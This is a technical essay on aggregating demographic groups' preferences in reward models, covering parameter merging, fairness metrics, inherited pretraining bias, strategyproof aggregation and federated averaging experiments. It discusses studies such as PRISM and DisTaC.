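A group's reward model represents its members well only if they mostly agree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. A language model without safety filtering wrote the answers, so many were objectionable. The largest differences between groups were:

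| Groups compared | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|
| Men, relative to women | 18% lower for toxicity, 20.9% lower for stereotypical bias |
| Conservatives, relative to liberals | 27% higher for emotional awareness, 27.9% higher for sensitivity |
| Black participants, relative to White ones | 44% higher for emotional awareness, 58% higher for sensitivity |
| Ages 51–60, relative to younger participants | 40.6% lower for helpfulness |

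These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating, not in points on the five-point scale.

Gender predicted ratings of toxicity but not of emotional awareness, while political orientation predicted ratings of emotional awareness but not of toxicity. A developer who trained one reward model for men and one for women would capture the disagreement about toxicity but hide the one between liberals and conservatives about emotional awareness inside both models.

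Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both men and women.

The group differences carried over into trained models. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models directly on each group's ratings, without a separate reward model. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. These differences are small, and another language model,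 GPT-4o-mini, scored the models. Its standard of emotional awareness may be closer to that of the liberal and White participants, so the results show that the groups' models differ but don't establish that some are better.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference. They trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and compared each with the original model:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
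|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one participant's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The amount of data could explain part of this. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring consensus discards most of the data. But averaging worked much better than keeping a single participant's rating, even though both leave one rating per answer. When one participant rates an answer 2 and two others rate it 4, the 2 lowers the average but doesn't change the majority vote. Coarser ratings also gave worse results, with a reduction of only 0.198 when the researchers converted the five-point scale to two options.

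This mildly supports averaging rather than majority voting, but for ratings on a common scale, not for parameters. Lower toxicity is also a goal most people share, so the experiment did not test whether anyone's preferences were treated fairly. The sample covered two Western countries and had too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers more places and more subjects. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They often chose value-laden or controversial topics. The models' ranking varied with where participants came from. Mistral 7B, for example, placed seven ranks higher among African participants than overall. But random samples of 100 people also reordered the top ten models considerably,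 so some regional differences may be due to chance.

Groups also differed in what they asked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections. Reward models trained on each group's conversations could therefore differ because of the topics, even if the groups would judge the same answers alike. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who had asked nearly the same question, individual differences remained. One such cluster, on whether God exists, had seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

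Even within one country, no model was most people's favorite. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when it appeared with three randomly chosen others.

Leaving groups out still does harm. Kirk and colleagues let different sets of participants pick the model with the highest average rating, then checked how everyone else would have rated it. When only men chose, people who were not men tended to be worse off. When 100 White Americans chose, the average rating across the US population was higher than when a representative sample of 100 did, but non-White participants were worse off. That result is a reason to give minorities some protection even if their members do not all agree.

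Whether a sample is representative also depends on the choice of groups. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study on personalized models, the US and British samples of 300 people each matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Those quotas would not correct a shortage of religious participants, who matter most in the bereavement example.

### Equal scores and equal influence

Computer scientists often define fairness differently, as some statistical equality between groups in a model's outputs. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to reward models in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. For each group, they average the probability that the model gives to the answer the labeler chose. If the average is 0.71 for X and 0.64 for Y, the gap is 0.07.

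Demographic parity requires these averages to be equal, or within a set tolerance. Equalized odds, as Choi and colleagues define it, applies the same test separately to pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. Their version of counterfactual fairness compares only people who share an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age in an educational chatbot. During training, they add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss and increase the penalty while the gap exceeds the tolerance.

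A merge can satisfy demographic parity and still combine preferences badly. Suppose groups X and Y always prefer opposite responses, and the merged model scores X's choice 1.1 higher on weddings and Y's choice 1.1 higher on funerals. Each group's choice then has a 0.75 probability of being preferred on one subject and 0.25 on the other. Both groups average 0.5, so parity holds. It would hold even if X cared only about funerals and Y only about weddings, though both groups would then be happier with the two decisions reversed.

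Conversely, a rule can give every person an equal vote and still fail the test. If X's majority prevails on both subjects by the same margin, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.5. Demographic parity measures how well the model's scores match each group's choices, but it doesn't account for the group's size or how much its members care, which are the things an aggregation rule has to weigh.

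The experiments measure yet another kind of unfairness, stereotyping. Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information to answer it. With the small model Gemma-2-2b, the demographic-parity constraint cut the bias score on such questions from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy fell only from 63.91% to 63.20%. Bias also fell for the other two models. But the comparison was with the original language models, not with an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM, so the data may account for some of the gain. Stereotyping of religious people in answers could also fall without religious labelers gaining influence.

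Merging makes these constraints harder to impose. Each reward model is trained on only one group's comparisons, so the developer can check parity only after the merge. The groups could keep their comparisons private by each testing the merged model on their own data and reporting a single average. If the gap were large, the developer could change the coefficients, but there might be no choice that closes it. Small groups would also report noisy averages. In Choi and colleagues' guarantee, the statistical error shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes four times as much data from that group.

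### A process people could accept

Each of these choices, from the groups to their weights, can be reasonably defended, and people who would lose by it can reasonably object. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concluded from this kind of disagreement that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles.

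Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this into a procedural account in *A Matter of Principle*. They argue that aiming for a helpful, honest and harmless system gives incomplete guidance and rests on the wrong kind of justification, because it ignores what the developer owes to the people the system affects. In their view, those people need a justification they could accept in a society with many beliefs about value, so AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar comparison with democracy and adds that people should actively endorse the principles.

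Asking people for their preferences does not by itself make a process fair. Schuster and Kilov distinguish two reasons for accepting a decision we disagree with. We accept a surgeon's judgment because the surgeon probably knows better, and an election result because the procedure was legitimate. They argue that RLHF offers neither reason on morally controversial questions, because labelers are not moral experts and supplying data does not give them a say in how the developer uses it.

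A rule hidden in a merging step does especially badly by this standard. The labelers may not know which group they were in, what its coefficient was or that a merge took place, so they have nothing specific to contest. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) warns that annotators' unscrutinized latitude in deciding which answer is better can create a false sense of ethical compliance. The developer who merges the models has similar latitude in choosing the coefficients, and that choice affects all the annotators at once.

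A developer could partly fix this by publishing the merge coefficients, which are a short list of numbers, along with the groups and the reasons for both. People still couldn't tell from these who prevails, because reward scales and merging errors matter too. It would be more useful to publish the merged model's rankings of a few hundred disputed pairs next to each group's own, and to give people a way to challenge the groups they were put in.

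Procedures also need to be justified, because someone has to decide who takes part and how they vote, which again raises the choice between groups and persons. According to CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Kevin Baum and Andre Steingrüber find democratic procedures for alignment harder to justify than people commonly suppose, and think that relying purely on experts is no better. But if the rule is published, people who reject it can at least argue against it.

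### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aligning AI with aggregated preferences at all. They point out that a labeler may be reporting what they would personally enjoy, what would be best all things considered, or how well an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Averaging everyone's answers might be a fair way to estimate enjoyment, but it does not settle whether the chatbot should reproduce the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto over that.

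Judgments of harm raise the same problem. If most labelers fail to notice an antisemitic trope, giving each of them an equal say produces a model that fails to detect it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving more weight to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. Labels are then evidence about what matters, and the best way to combine them depends on what they are evidence of. Equal coefficients could be right for tastes in style but wrong for recognizing slurs, yet a plain merge applies the same coefficients to both. And if X's labelers reported what they enjoyed while Y's applied a written guideline, their average would not measure anything in particular.

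Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing aggregated preferences with standards that the affected people negotiate for each role an AI system plays. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on a single scale that compares everyone's preferences. Where people can't agree and the effects on others are small, separate systems can serve them. Where negotiation is impractical, the standards could be ones that people would agree to if they did negotiate. This last suggestion is the weakest, because whoever decides what people would have agreed to has as much unchecked power as the developer who picks the coefficients.

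The proposal does identify an option that averaging can miss. Religious and secular labelers might both accept the rule that a chatbot should offer religious comfort to users who have mentioned their faith and secular comfort to everyone else. But if each group labeled every conversation as though the user shared its outlook, the religious group's model would always favor the religious reply and the secular group's the secular one. If the strength of each group's preference were the same across conversations, any weighted average of the two rewards would favor the same kind of reply for all users, or favor neither.

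## What determines how much each group counts

Giving two groups equal merge coefficients doesn't guarantee them equal influence. Suppose a single parameter controls how the model scores religious replies relative to secular ones, with higher values favoring religious replies. Training raises the parameter by 1 for group 1 and lowers it by 3 for group 2. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the merged change is (1 − 3) / 2 = −1, so the merged model moves toward secular replies, as group 2 wanted. The two changes would cancel out only with coefficients of 0.75 for group 1 and 0.25 for group 2.

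With many parameters, the direction of an update matters as well as its size. Let d be the list of how much each parameter affects the score difference between two replies. For small updates, group i changes that difference in the merged model by

wᵢ × length(τᵢ) × length(d) × cos(angle between τᵢ and d),

where wᵢ is the merge coefficient, τᵢ is the update, and length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The developer sets only wᵢ.

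### The size of the update

The update to a group's parameters is the sum of many small training steps. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the number of steps depends on the amount of data and the number of passes through it. With batches of 16 comparisons and two passes, a group with 8,000 comparisons gets 1,000 steps and a group with 2,000 gets 250. The larger group's update would be four times as long if all steps pointed the same way, and about twice as long if they pointed in random directions.

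Federated averaging adds to this advantage because it also weights each client by its number of examples. In a single round, a group with four times the data could therefore move the average eight to sixteen times as far, though the gap would be smaller if training leveled off early. A group whose members agree also tends to need a larger update than a divided one, because its reward scale is larger.

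Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, for eight image-recognition tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the updates five to seven times as long. They merged eight models, only one of them trained at the higher rate, and compared the merged model's accuracy with that of the individual models.

| Merging method | Accuracy kept, similar update lengths | Accuracy kept, one long update |
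|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic (adds the updates, multiplied by a constant) | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| TIES | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| WUDI-Merging | 93.9% | 52.6% |

The paper's text gives losses of up to 14%, but its results table includes larger ones. Task arithmetic is the closest of the three methods to plain averaging and had the smallest losses.

Updates for different tasks are usually nearly perpendicular. If one update is five times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the longer update and only 0.20 with the shorter one, so the merged model behaves almost entirely like the model with the longer update. These tasks all had correct answers, so the damage showed up as lost accuracy. When groups disagree, a change that hurts one group can benefit another, and an average over groups may not reveal the harm.

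Models with low-confidence predictions also merged badly. When Yoshida and colleagues made their classifiers less confident by training them on softened labels, task arithmetic kept only 58.3% of the individual models' accuracy, and WUDI-Merging only 40.8%. The same could happen to a divided group's reward model, whose low confidence correctly reflects the group's disagreement. If it correctly predicts a 60–40 split, the reward difference is only 0.4, and a small disturbance from the other groups' updates can reverse it.

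### Groups that agree with one another

Even if all updates have the same length, groups with similar preferences reinforce each other. Suppose ten groups each have a coefficient of 0.1. Four of them are neighboring countries with identical updates, and the other six groups' updates are at right angles to that shared update and to each other. The merged update then contains 40% of the four countries' shared update and 10% of each of the others.

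For updates of equal length, the share of group i's update that survives the merge is

the sum over all groups j of wⱼ × cos(angle between τᵢ and τⱼ),

including group i itself, whose cosine is 1. This sum can be negative. Suppose nine of ten groups have cosines of 0.5 with each other and −0.2 with the tenth. Each of the nine keeps 48% of its update, while the tenth gets 0.1 − 9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.08. The merge therefore moves the model slightly away from what the tenth group wants, although that group had the same coefficient as everyone else. If the tenth group's concern is also a feature that the other models never learned, the p² effect weakens it further.

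Whether this is unfair depends on what the groups are. If the four countries are separate populations that agree, their agreement arguably should count. But if a developer has split one population into four, the extra weight comes from the split. The developer could compute the cosines and make near-identical groups share one coefficient. In the first example, the four countries would get 1/28 each and the other six groups 1/7 each. This would be wrong for four populations that reached the same view separately, because it treats their agreement as duplication.

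Disagreement between groups also shortens the merged update. If ten groups' updates each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their average has length 0.32, so the merged model stays much closer to the starting model than any group's own model does.

### The starting model's own preferences

Whatever coefficients the groups get, the starting model enters the merge with a coefficient of 1, because each group's model is the starting model plus an update. Training on a group's comparisons can correct the starting model's biases, but averaging does not reduce a bias that all the group models still share. It would mostly cancel errors that were independent across many groups. Suppose one group prefers the religious reply by 1.1 and another prefers the secular reply by 1.1, and both groups' models inherit an error of 0.3 in favor of the secular reply. The first model then favors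 the religious reply by 0.8, the second favors the secular reply by 1.4, and their equal average favors the secular reply by the full 0.3. A policy trained at β = 5 would give the secular reply about 4.5 times as often as the religious one, if the two start out equally likely.

There is good evidence that reward models keep biases from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

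To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between these models and one built on Qwen, a third model family. The experiments covered only two kinds of value, so other biases may be easier or harder to train away.

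Most labeler groups have far less data than this. The 1,500 participants in PRISM held only about 8,000 conversations in total, so a reward model trained on one group's share would probably keep much of the starting model's bias. A developer also cannot offset the biases of a Llama model and a Gemma model by averaging their parameters, because the architectures differ. The developer can average their rewards instead, after putting the scores on a common scale.

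### Two audits of reward models

Two audits from 2025 compared existing reward models with the preferences of demographic groups. They did not test merged models, but a developer might well start a merge from one of the audited models.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on the ratings in PRISM. For every pair of answers that a participant had rated, they checked whether the reward model ranked the pair the same way. They then calculated the agreement rate for each group and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups:

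| Attribute | Smallest gap in any model (percentage points) | Largest gap in any model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The gaps between religious groups probably make the problem look worse than it is, because the gap between the best and worst of many small categories can be large by chance. One model's gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant. The gaps between ethnic groups were smaller but statistically significant in all nine models.

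Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and compared the rewards for these answers. Answers written as a non-religious person had a mean reward of −6.3, compared with −6.9 for a Christian, −7.1 for a Muslim and −7.2 for a Buddhist. Answers written as a non-binary person scored −6.0, compared with −5.5 for women and −5.6 for men. These rewards are weaker evidence than the agreement rates, because a language model's imitation of a Buddhist may be a caricature that real Buddhists would dislike.

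The other audit, *Reward Model Perspectives*, covered seven open reward models. Its main dataset, OpinionQA, contains the answers of 60 American demographic groups to 493 survey questions. The audit converted each model's scores for the answer options into percentages and compared these with each group's answers. The models best matched Southerners with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well. Different models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, ranging by attribute from 0.91 for income to 0.05 for US citizenship.

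The underlying language model is only one source of these gaps. Li and colleagues found clearly different gaps in two reward models built on the same language model, and attributed the difference to the reward models' preference data.

Prompting a reward model to represent a particular group did not reliably bring it closer to that group's opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* tested three kinds of prompts, such as an instruction to answer as a woman would, and most models matched the group better without them.

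Retraining worked better but reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models to give equal scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. In the Llama-based model, the average gap across attributes fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but accuracy on a test of difficult chat comparisons fell from 84.9% to 73.9%. The loss is unsurprising, since a reward model could meet the equality goal perfectly by giving every answer the same score. A developer could retrain the starting model this way before the groups train their own versions. A neutral starting point is desirable on disputed questions, and each group's comparisons could then move its model in the direction the group prefers.

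### Why a mean rewards exaggeration

The discussion so far assumes that every group reports its preferences honestly. An aggregation rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, and averaging does not meet this standard. Suppose nine of ten groups lower a parameter by 0.5 and the tenth wants the merged model to raise it by 1. If the tenth group honestly submits +1, the average is −0.35. If it submits +14.5, the average is exactly +1. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) notes that a single participant can move an average to any point.

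An organization that trains its own reward model can exaggerate its preferences by multiplying its update by a constant. Labelers who supply only comparisons can exaggerate theirs by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would. If a group's labelers choose the religious reply 75% of the time, the reward difference is 1.1, but it rises to 4.6 if they agree to choose that reply 99% of the time.

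A labeler can also gain by misreporting the direction of their preference weights. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers and two features. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Answer A has feature values (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0).

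| Labeler 1 reports | Total reported reward of A | Total reported reward of B | Winner | Labeler 1's true reward | Labeler 2's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | 1 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 | 0 |

If labeler 1 pretends to dislike what labeler 2 wants, labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie succeeds under maximin. In the worst case, a single labeler who claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values can eliminate nearly all the welfare that honest reports would have produced.

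Putting the groups' rewards on a common scale doesn't remove the incentive to misreport them. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied groups that submit reward models to a company, which then trains a policy on their weighted sum. They required all rewards to be at least 0 and each group's rewards either to add up to 1 or to have a maximum of 1. A group whose least favorite answer has a positive reward can still gain by reporting a lower reward for that answer, which makes the group appear more polarized than it is. Groups may also overstate their size. In experiments that combined language models by parameter averaging, Sun and colleagues again found that groups could gain by misreporting.

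Their solution is to charge each group for the loss its participation causes the others. A group that exaggerates then pays for the damage, so honesty becomes its best strategy. This could work for hospitals or company departments that share the cost of a model. But it is hard to imagine charging Muslims or people over 65 for their influence on a chatbot, and a rich group could afford the payments more easily than a poor one.

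*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to design a weighted average in which honest workers gain more influence or payment over time than dishonest ones. This requires many rounds of feedback, but a developer who merges finished reward models averages them only once.

Under pooled training, annotators who understand the implicit Borda count can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as An and Du point out. But exploiting any of these rules takes knowledge and coordination, which scattered crowd workers usually lack. The risk is probably greatest in federated learning, where the participants may be organizations that train their own models and know how the server combines them.

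### Medians and what they cost minorities

A median limits the effect of exaggeration because making an extreme report more extreme doesn't change it. If three groups change a parameter by +1, +1 and −3, the mean is −0.33 and the median is +1. If the third group submits −300 instead, the median is still +1. With two groups, a median offers no protection, since any value between the two reports is a median and the natural choice, the midpoint, is the mean.

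The simplest way to merge models with a median is to take the median of each parameter separately, called the coordinate-wise median. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it for linear reward models, with an allowance for uncertainty in each labeler's estimated weights. They prove that the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler. With many labelers and enough data from each, the resulting policy also approaches the one with the highest average welfare.

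The proof makes the strong assumption that the policy can raise or lower every feature independently of the others. A reply to a bereaved user, for example, cannot be both very short and full of practical advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that without such assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves only 1/k of the best possible total welfare in some cases. This follows from a classical theorem of voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed voter, consider only two fixed options, or choose at random among such rules.

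Coordinate-wise medians can also give no weight to minorities' preferences. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe three voters who submit (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If these are the weights of three groups that each care about a different feature, each feature has a weight of zero in two of the three groups, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and the merged model gives no weight to any feature the groups care about.

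The result is worse if each group slightly dislikes the other groups' features and gives them a weight of −0.1 instead of 0. The merged weights are then all −0.1. Adding one unit of every feature to a reply would raise its reward by 0.8 in each group's model but lower it by 0.3 in the merged model, which violates unanimity.

The geometric median avoids this. It is the list of parameters with the smallest total distance to the groups' lists. In effect, each group pulls the merged model toward its own parameters with the same force, however far away they are. For the three voters, it gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean. The geometric median is always a weighted average of the groups' parameters, so for linear reward models it respects unanimity.

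El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that a minority of colluding voters cannot move the geometric median wherever they want, but that it isn't fully strategyproof. In a simple example, a voter can get about 15% closer to the desired result by lying, and there is no upper limit on this gain across all possible cases. The incentive to lie is strongest when most of the disagreement lies along one dimension, such as religious against secular. Voters then gain by moving their reports closer to that dimension, which polarizes the reports further and strengthens the incentive for everyone else. The possible gain is limited when there are many voters and disagreement is spread more evenly across dimensions.

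The coordinate-wise and geometric medians can both give a majority complete control. If six of ten groups submit identical updates, both medians equal that update whatever the other four submit, whereas a mean would give those four 40% of the weight. A median therefore reduces the power of an extreme group but increases that of a coalition of similar groups, which is a bad tradeoff for a developer who trained separate reward models to protect minorities.

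### Correcting the parameters

A developer can largely correct differences in update size caused by training settings, most easily by training every group's model with the same learning rate and number of steps. Another option is to rescale the updates to equal length or lower the coefficients of the longer ones, which has the same effect on the merged model. Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking long updates rather than stretching short ones. Their image models stayed accurate over a wide range of shrinking, but did worse than the pretrained model on every task when updates were stretched to three times their length. After shrinking an update, they briefly trained the model to reproduce its original outputs. This raised the result for task arithmetic from 71.8% to 78.2%, about the same as when the updates had similar lengths.

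If the starting model is biased, shrinking a group's update can also reverse which reply the group's model scores higher. Suppose the starting model scores the secular reply 0.4 higher than the religious one, and a group's update shifts the difference by 0.9 toward the religious reply. The group's model then scores the religious reply 0.5 higher. If the developer shrinks the update to a third of its length, the shift is only 0.3, and the group's model scores the secular reply 0.1 higher. Rescaling also removes differences in length that reflect how strongly a group feels.

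Equal lengths don't stop groups from lying about direction either. In the example with two labelers, scaling the false report (1, −1) to length 1 gives (0.71, −0.71). Answer B still wins, with a total of 0.53 against 0.50.

Even when groups report their preferences honestly and their updates have equal length, they can have unequal influence over a particular answer. Suppose the first coordinate of an update controls religious comfort and the second controls formatting. Group 1's update is (1, 0), and group 2's is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, but group 2's comparisons also taught its model about formatting. The equal average is (0.2, 0.4), so group 1 prevails on religious comfort and group 2 prevails on formatting, which group 1 had no view on. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how much group 2 cares about formatting, which the lengths of the updates don't measure.

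Converting rewards into answers adds another distortion. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out that people's welfare is a nonlinear function of a model's parameters. In their setting, the model chooses between two answers with probabilities given by the logistic function. Raising an answer's reward lead from 0 to 1 increases its probability from 50% to 73%, but raising the lead from 3 to 4 increases it only from 95% to 98%. Two groups can therefore change the rewards by the same amount and have very different effects on how often users see each answer.

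Wojtowicz and colleagues propose choosing a model by its effects on people's welfare instead of by its parameters. One of their rules asks participants only which answer they prefer to each question, then settles each question by a vote. Participants gain nothing by exaggerating, because votes don't record how strongly they prefer an answer, but a minority can lose every vote. Another rule, random dictatorship, gives each participant an equal chance of being chosen and follows the chosen participant's preferences. It is also strategyproof, and a single model can reproduce the rule's average effect on everyone's welfare. These results assume rewards that are linear in fixed features, so they may hold only approximately for deep reward models.

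A developer who merges deep models can still measure each group's influence over answers directly by leaving out one group at a time, merging the rest, and counting how many disputed pairs of answers change order. This takes no training, so with ten groups it requires only ten extra merges and the scoring of some test pairs. The developer also has to leave out similar groups together, because removing one of four near-identical groups may change very little even if the four jointly decide the result.

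## Experiments on averaging the models of groups that disagree

A direct test of merging would train one reward model per demographic group, average the models' parameters once, and report how often the merged model agrees with each group. No published study appears to have done this. Oh and colleagues could have run this test, because they fine-tuned seven country models from one starting model, but they kept the models separate. Xie and colleagues merged finished models, but these were trained for objectives such as humor rather than for groups of people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates 60 raters in three groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers, but its method keeps the groups' preferences separate during reward learning.

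The missing experiment would take little compute, since merging requires no training. It would need many pairs on which the groups disagree, because a merged model can score well on pairs that everyone ranks the same way. It should also average the same models' rewards, to show how much of any unfairness comes from averaging parameters rather than from averaging at all. Until someone runs it, the evidence has to come from experiments that differ from it in at least one important way.

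### Forty clients with opposite tastes

Kim and colleagues (August 2026) ran the closest experiment with groups whose preferences truly conflict. They had a language model write two answers to each of about 52,000 prompts. For half the prompts, one answer was at an elementary level and the other at PhD level. For the rest, one was humorous and the other serious. Forty simulated clients each received 1,300 comparisons and belonged to one of four groups: elementary and humorous, elementary and serious, PhD-level and humorous, or PhD-level and serious.

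Kim and colleagues used federated averaging to train Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. In each of 200 rounds, five clients trained the current model for 30 steps on their own comparisons, and the server averaged the resulting models. Unlike a usual reward model, this one reads both answers together before scoring each, so an answer's score can depend on the other answer.

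For comparison, the researchers also tried pooled training and training a separate model on each group's data. Every client then trained a copy of the resulting model a little further on its own comparisons. The researchers ran these experiments with 10 clients per group, and again with 15 in each elementary group and 5 in each PhD-level group.

| Average accuracy across clients | Equal groups, before local training | Equal groups, after ten local steps | Unequal groups, before local training | Unequal groups, after ten local steps |
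|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 50.45% | 52.15% | 59.85% | 60.50% |
| Separate model for each group | 92.20% | 91.45% | 92.10% | 91.50% |
| Parameter averaging | 50.40% | 93.45% | 61.80% | 61.75% |

With equal groups, the averaged model agreed with the clients 50.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. No single model could have done much better. Half the clients want the elementary answer and half want the PhD-level one, so half will disagree with whichever answer a model scores higher. The same is true of humor. Even a model that matched one group on every pair would average 50%, because it would match the opposite group on none and the other two on half.

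Before local training, accuracy by group ranged from about 20% for the elementary and serious group to about 80% for the PhD-level and humorous group. These two groups want opposite answers on every pair, so the model favored the PhD-level and humorous group's answer on about four pairs in five. Both groups had ten clients and the same amount of data.

Chance may have decided which group the model favored. The dissertation *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026) describes an earlier run with the same settings in which the model mostly favored humor, with accuracy above 60% for both humorous groups and below 40% for both serious ones. A likely reason is that each round averages only five of the 40 clients. Five clients can't represent four groups equally, so the final model depends partly on which clients took part in the last few rounds.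 A single merge of all the groups' models would avoid this particular problem.

The averaged model also gave the two answers in a pair different scores. The difference was about 2.4 on average, both where the model ranked the answers as the client did and where it didn't, whereas complete cancellation would have made the scores equal. If two answers start out equally likely, a policy trained at β = 1 on a difference of 2.4 gives the higher-scoring answer 11 times as often as the other.

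### What the averaging keeps and what it cancels

Ten steps of local training raised the averaged model's accuracy from 50.4% to 93.45%, slightly above that of the separate group models. The pooled model started at the same accuracy and reached only 52.15%.

Kim and colleagues explain this by saying that each client's model has to learn to detect what distinguishes the two answers, such as a humorous tone, and to learn which kind of answer the client prefers. Every client's model needs to detect the tone, so averaging reinforces that ability. But the clients disagree about which tone is better, so averaging largely cancels what their models learn about preference, as it cancels opposite weights on a shared feature in a linear model. Local training then only has to teach the model which tone its client prefers.

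Three results support this explanation. In a longer version of the experiment, clients that trained alone, without the averaged model, reached only 58.05% after 80 steps, so the averaged model must have contained something useful. Local training also corrected 92% of the pairs the averaged model had ranked wrongly and introduced errors in only 6% of those it had ranked correctly. Finally, the gradient changed about a tenth as much after one training step as it did for the other two kinds of model, so successive steps built on each other instead of partly undoing each other.

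The evidence is still indirect because it comes from accuracies, scores and gradients, not from a test of what the model's layers detect. The effect also depends on training settings. Parameter averaging lost most of its advantage over pooled training when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth. Kim also found that the two methods performed similarly if clients took only one step between averages.

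Even if the explanation is right, the recovery does not make the merged model fair, because local training produces 40 separate models, one for each client. This works well for anyone who wants personal reward models, but a developer training a single chatbot would have to use the merged model from before local training, which agreed with one group 80% of the time and with its opposite 20%.

### When some groups are larger

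With unequal groups, accuracy before local training ranged from near 10% for the PhD-level and serious group to 98% for the elementary and humorous group. The average was 61.8%, close to the 62.5% maximum for any single model. A model reaches that maximum by always preferring the elementary answer, which satisfies 30 of the 40 clients on those pairs, while accuracy on the humor pairs stays at 50% because the clients split 20–20. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the merge had worked almost perfectly, although it nearly always went against five of the clients.

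Group size does not explain the whole pattern. The model matched the elementary and humorous group's preferences 98% of the time, so it must have preferred humorous answers almost every time, even though the clients were evenly divided on humor. The elementary and serious group also had 15 clients, but the model must have chosen against that group's preference on nearly all the humor pairs, so its accuracy for the group can't have been much above 50%.

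Ten steps of local training didn't help, leaving the average at 61.75%. On the pairs it ranked wrongly, the model now scored the client's preferred answer an average of 27 points lower than the other answer, compared with 2.3 points when the groups were equal. For 97% of these pairs, a single training step moved the scores in the right direction, but after ten steps only 2% had changed order.

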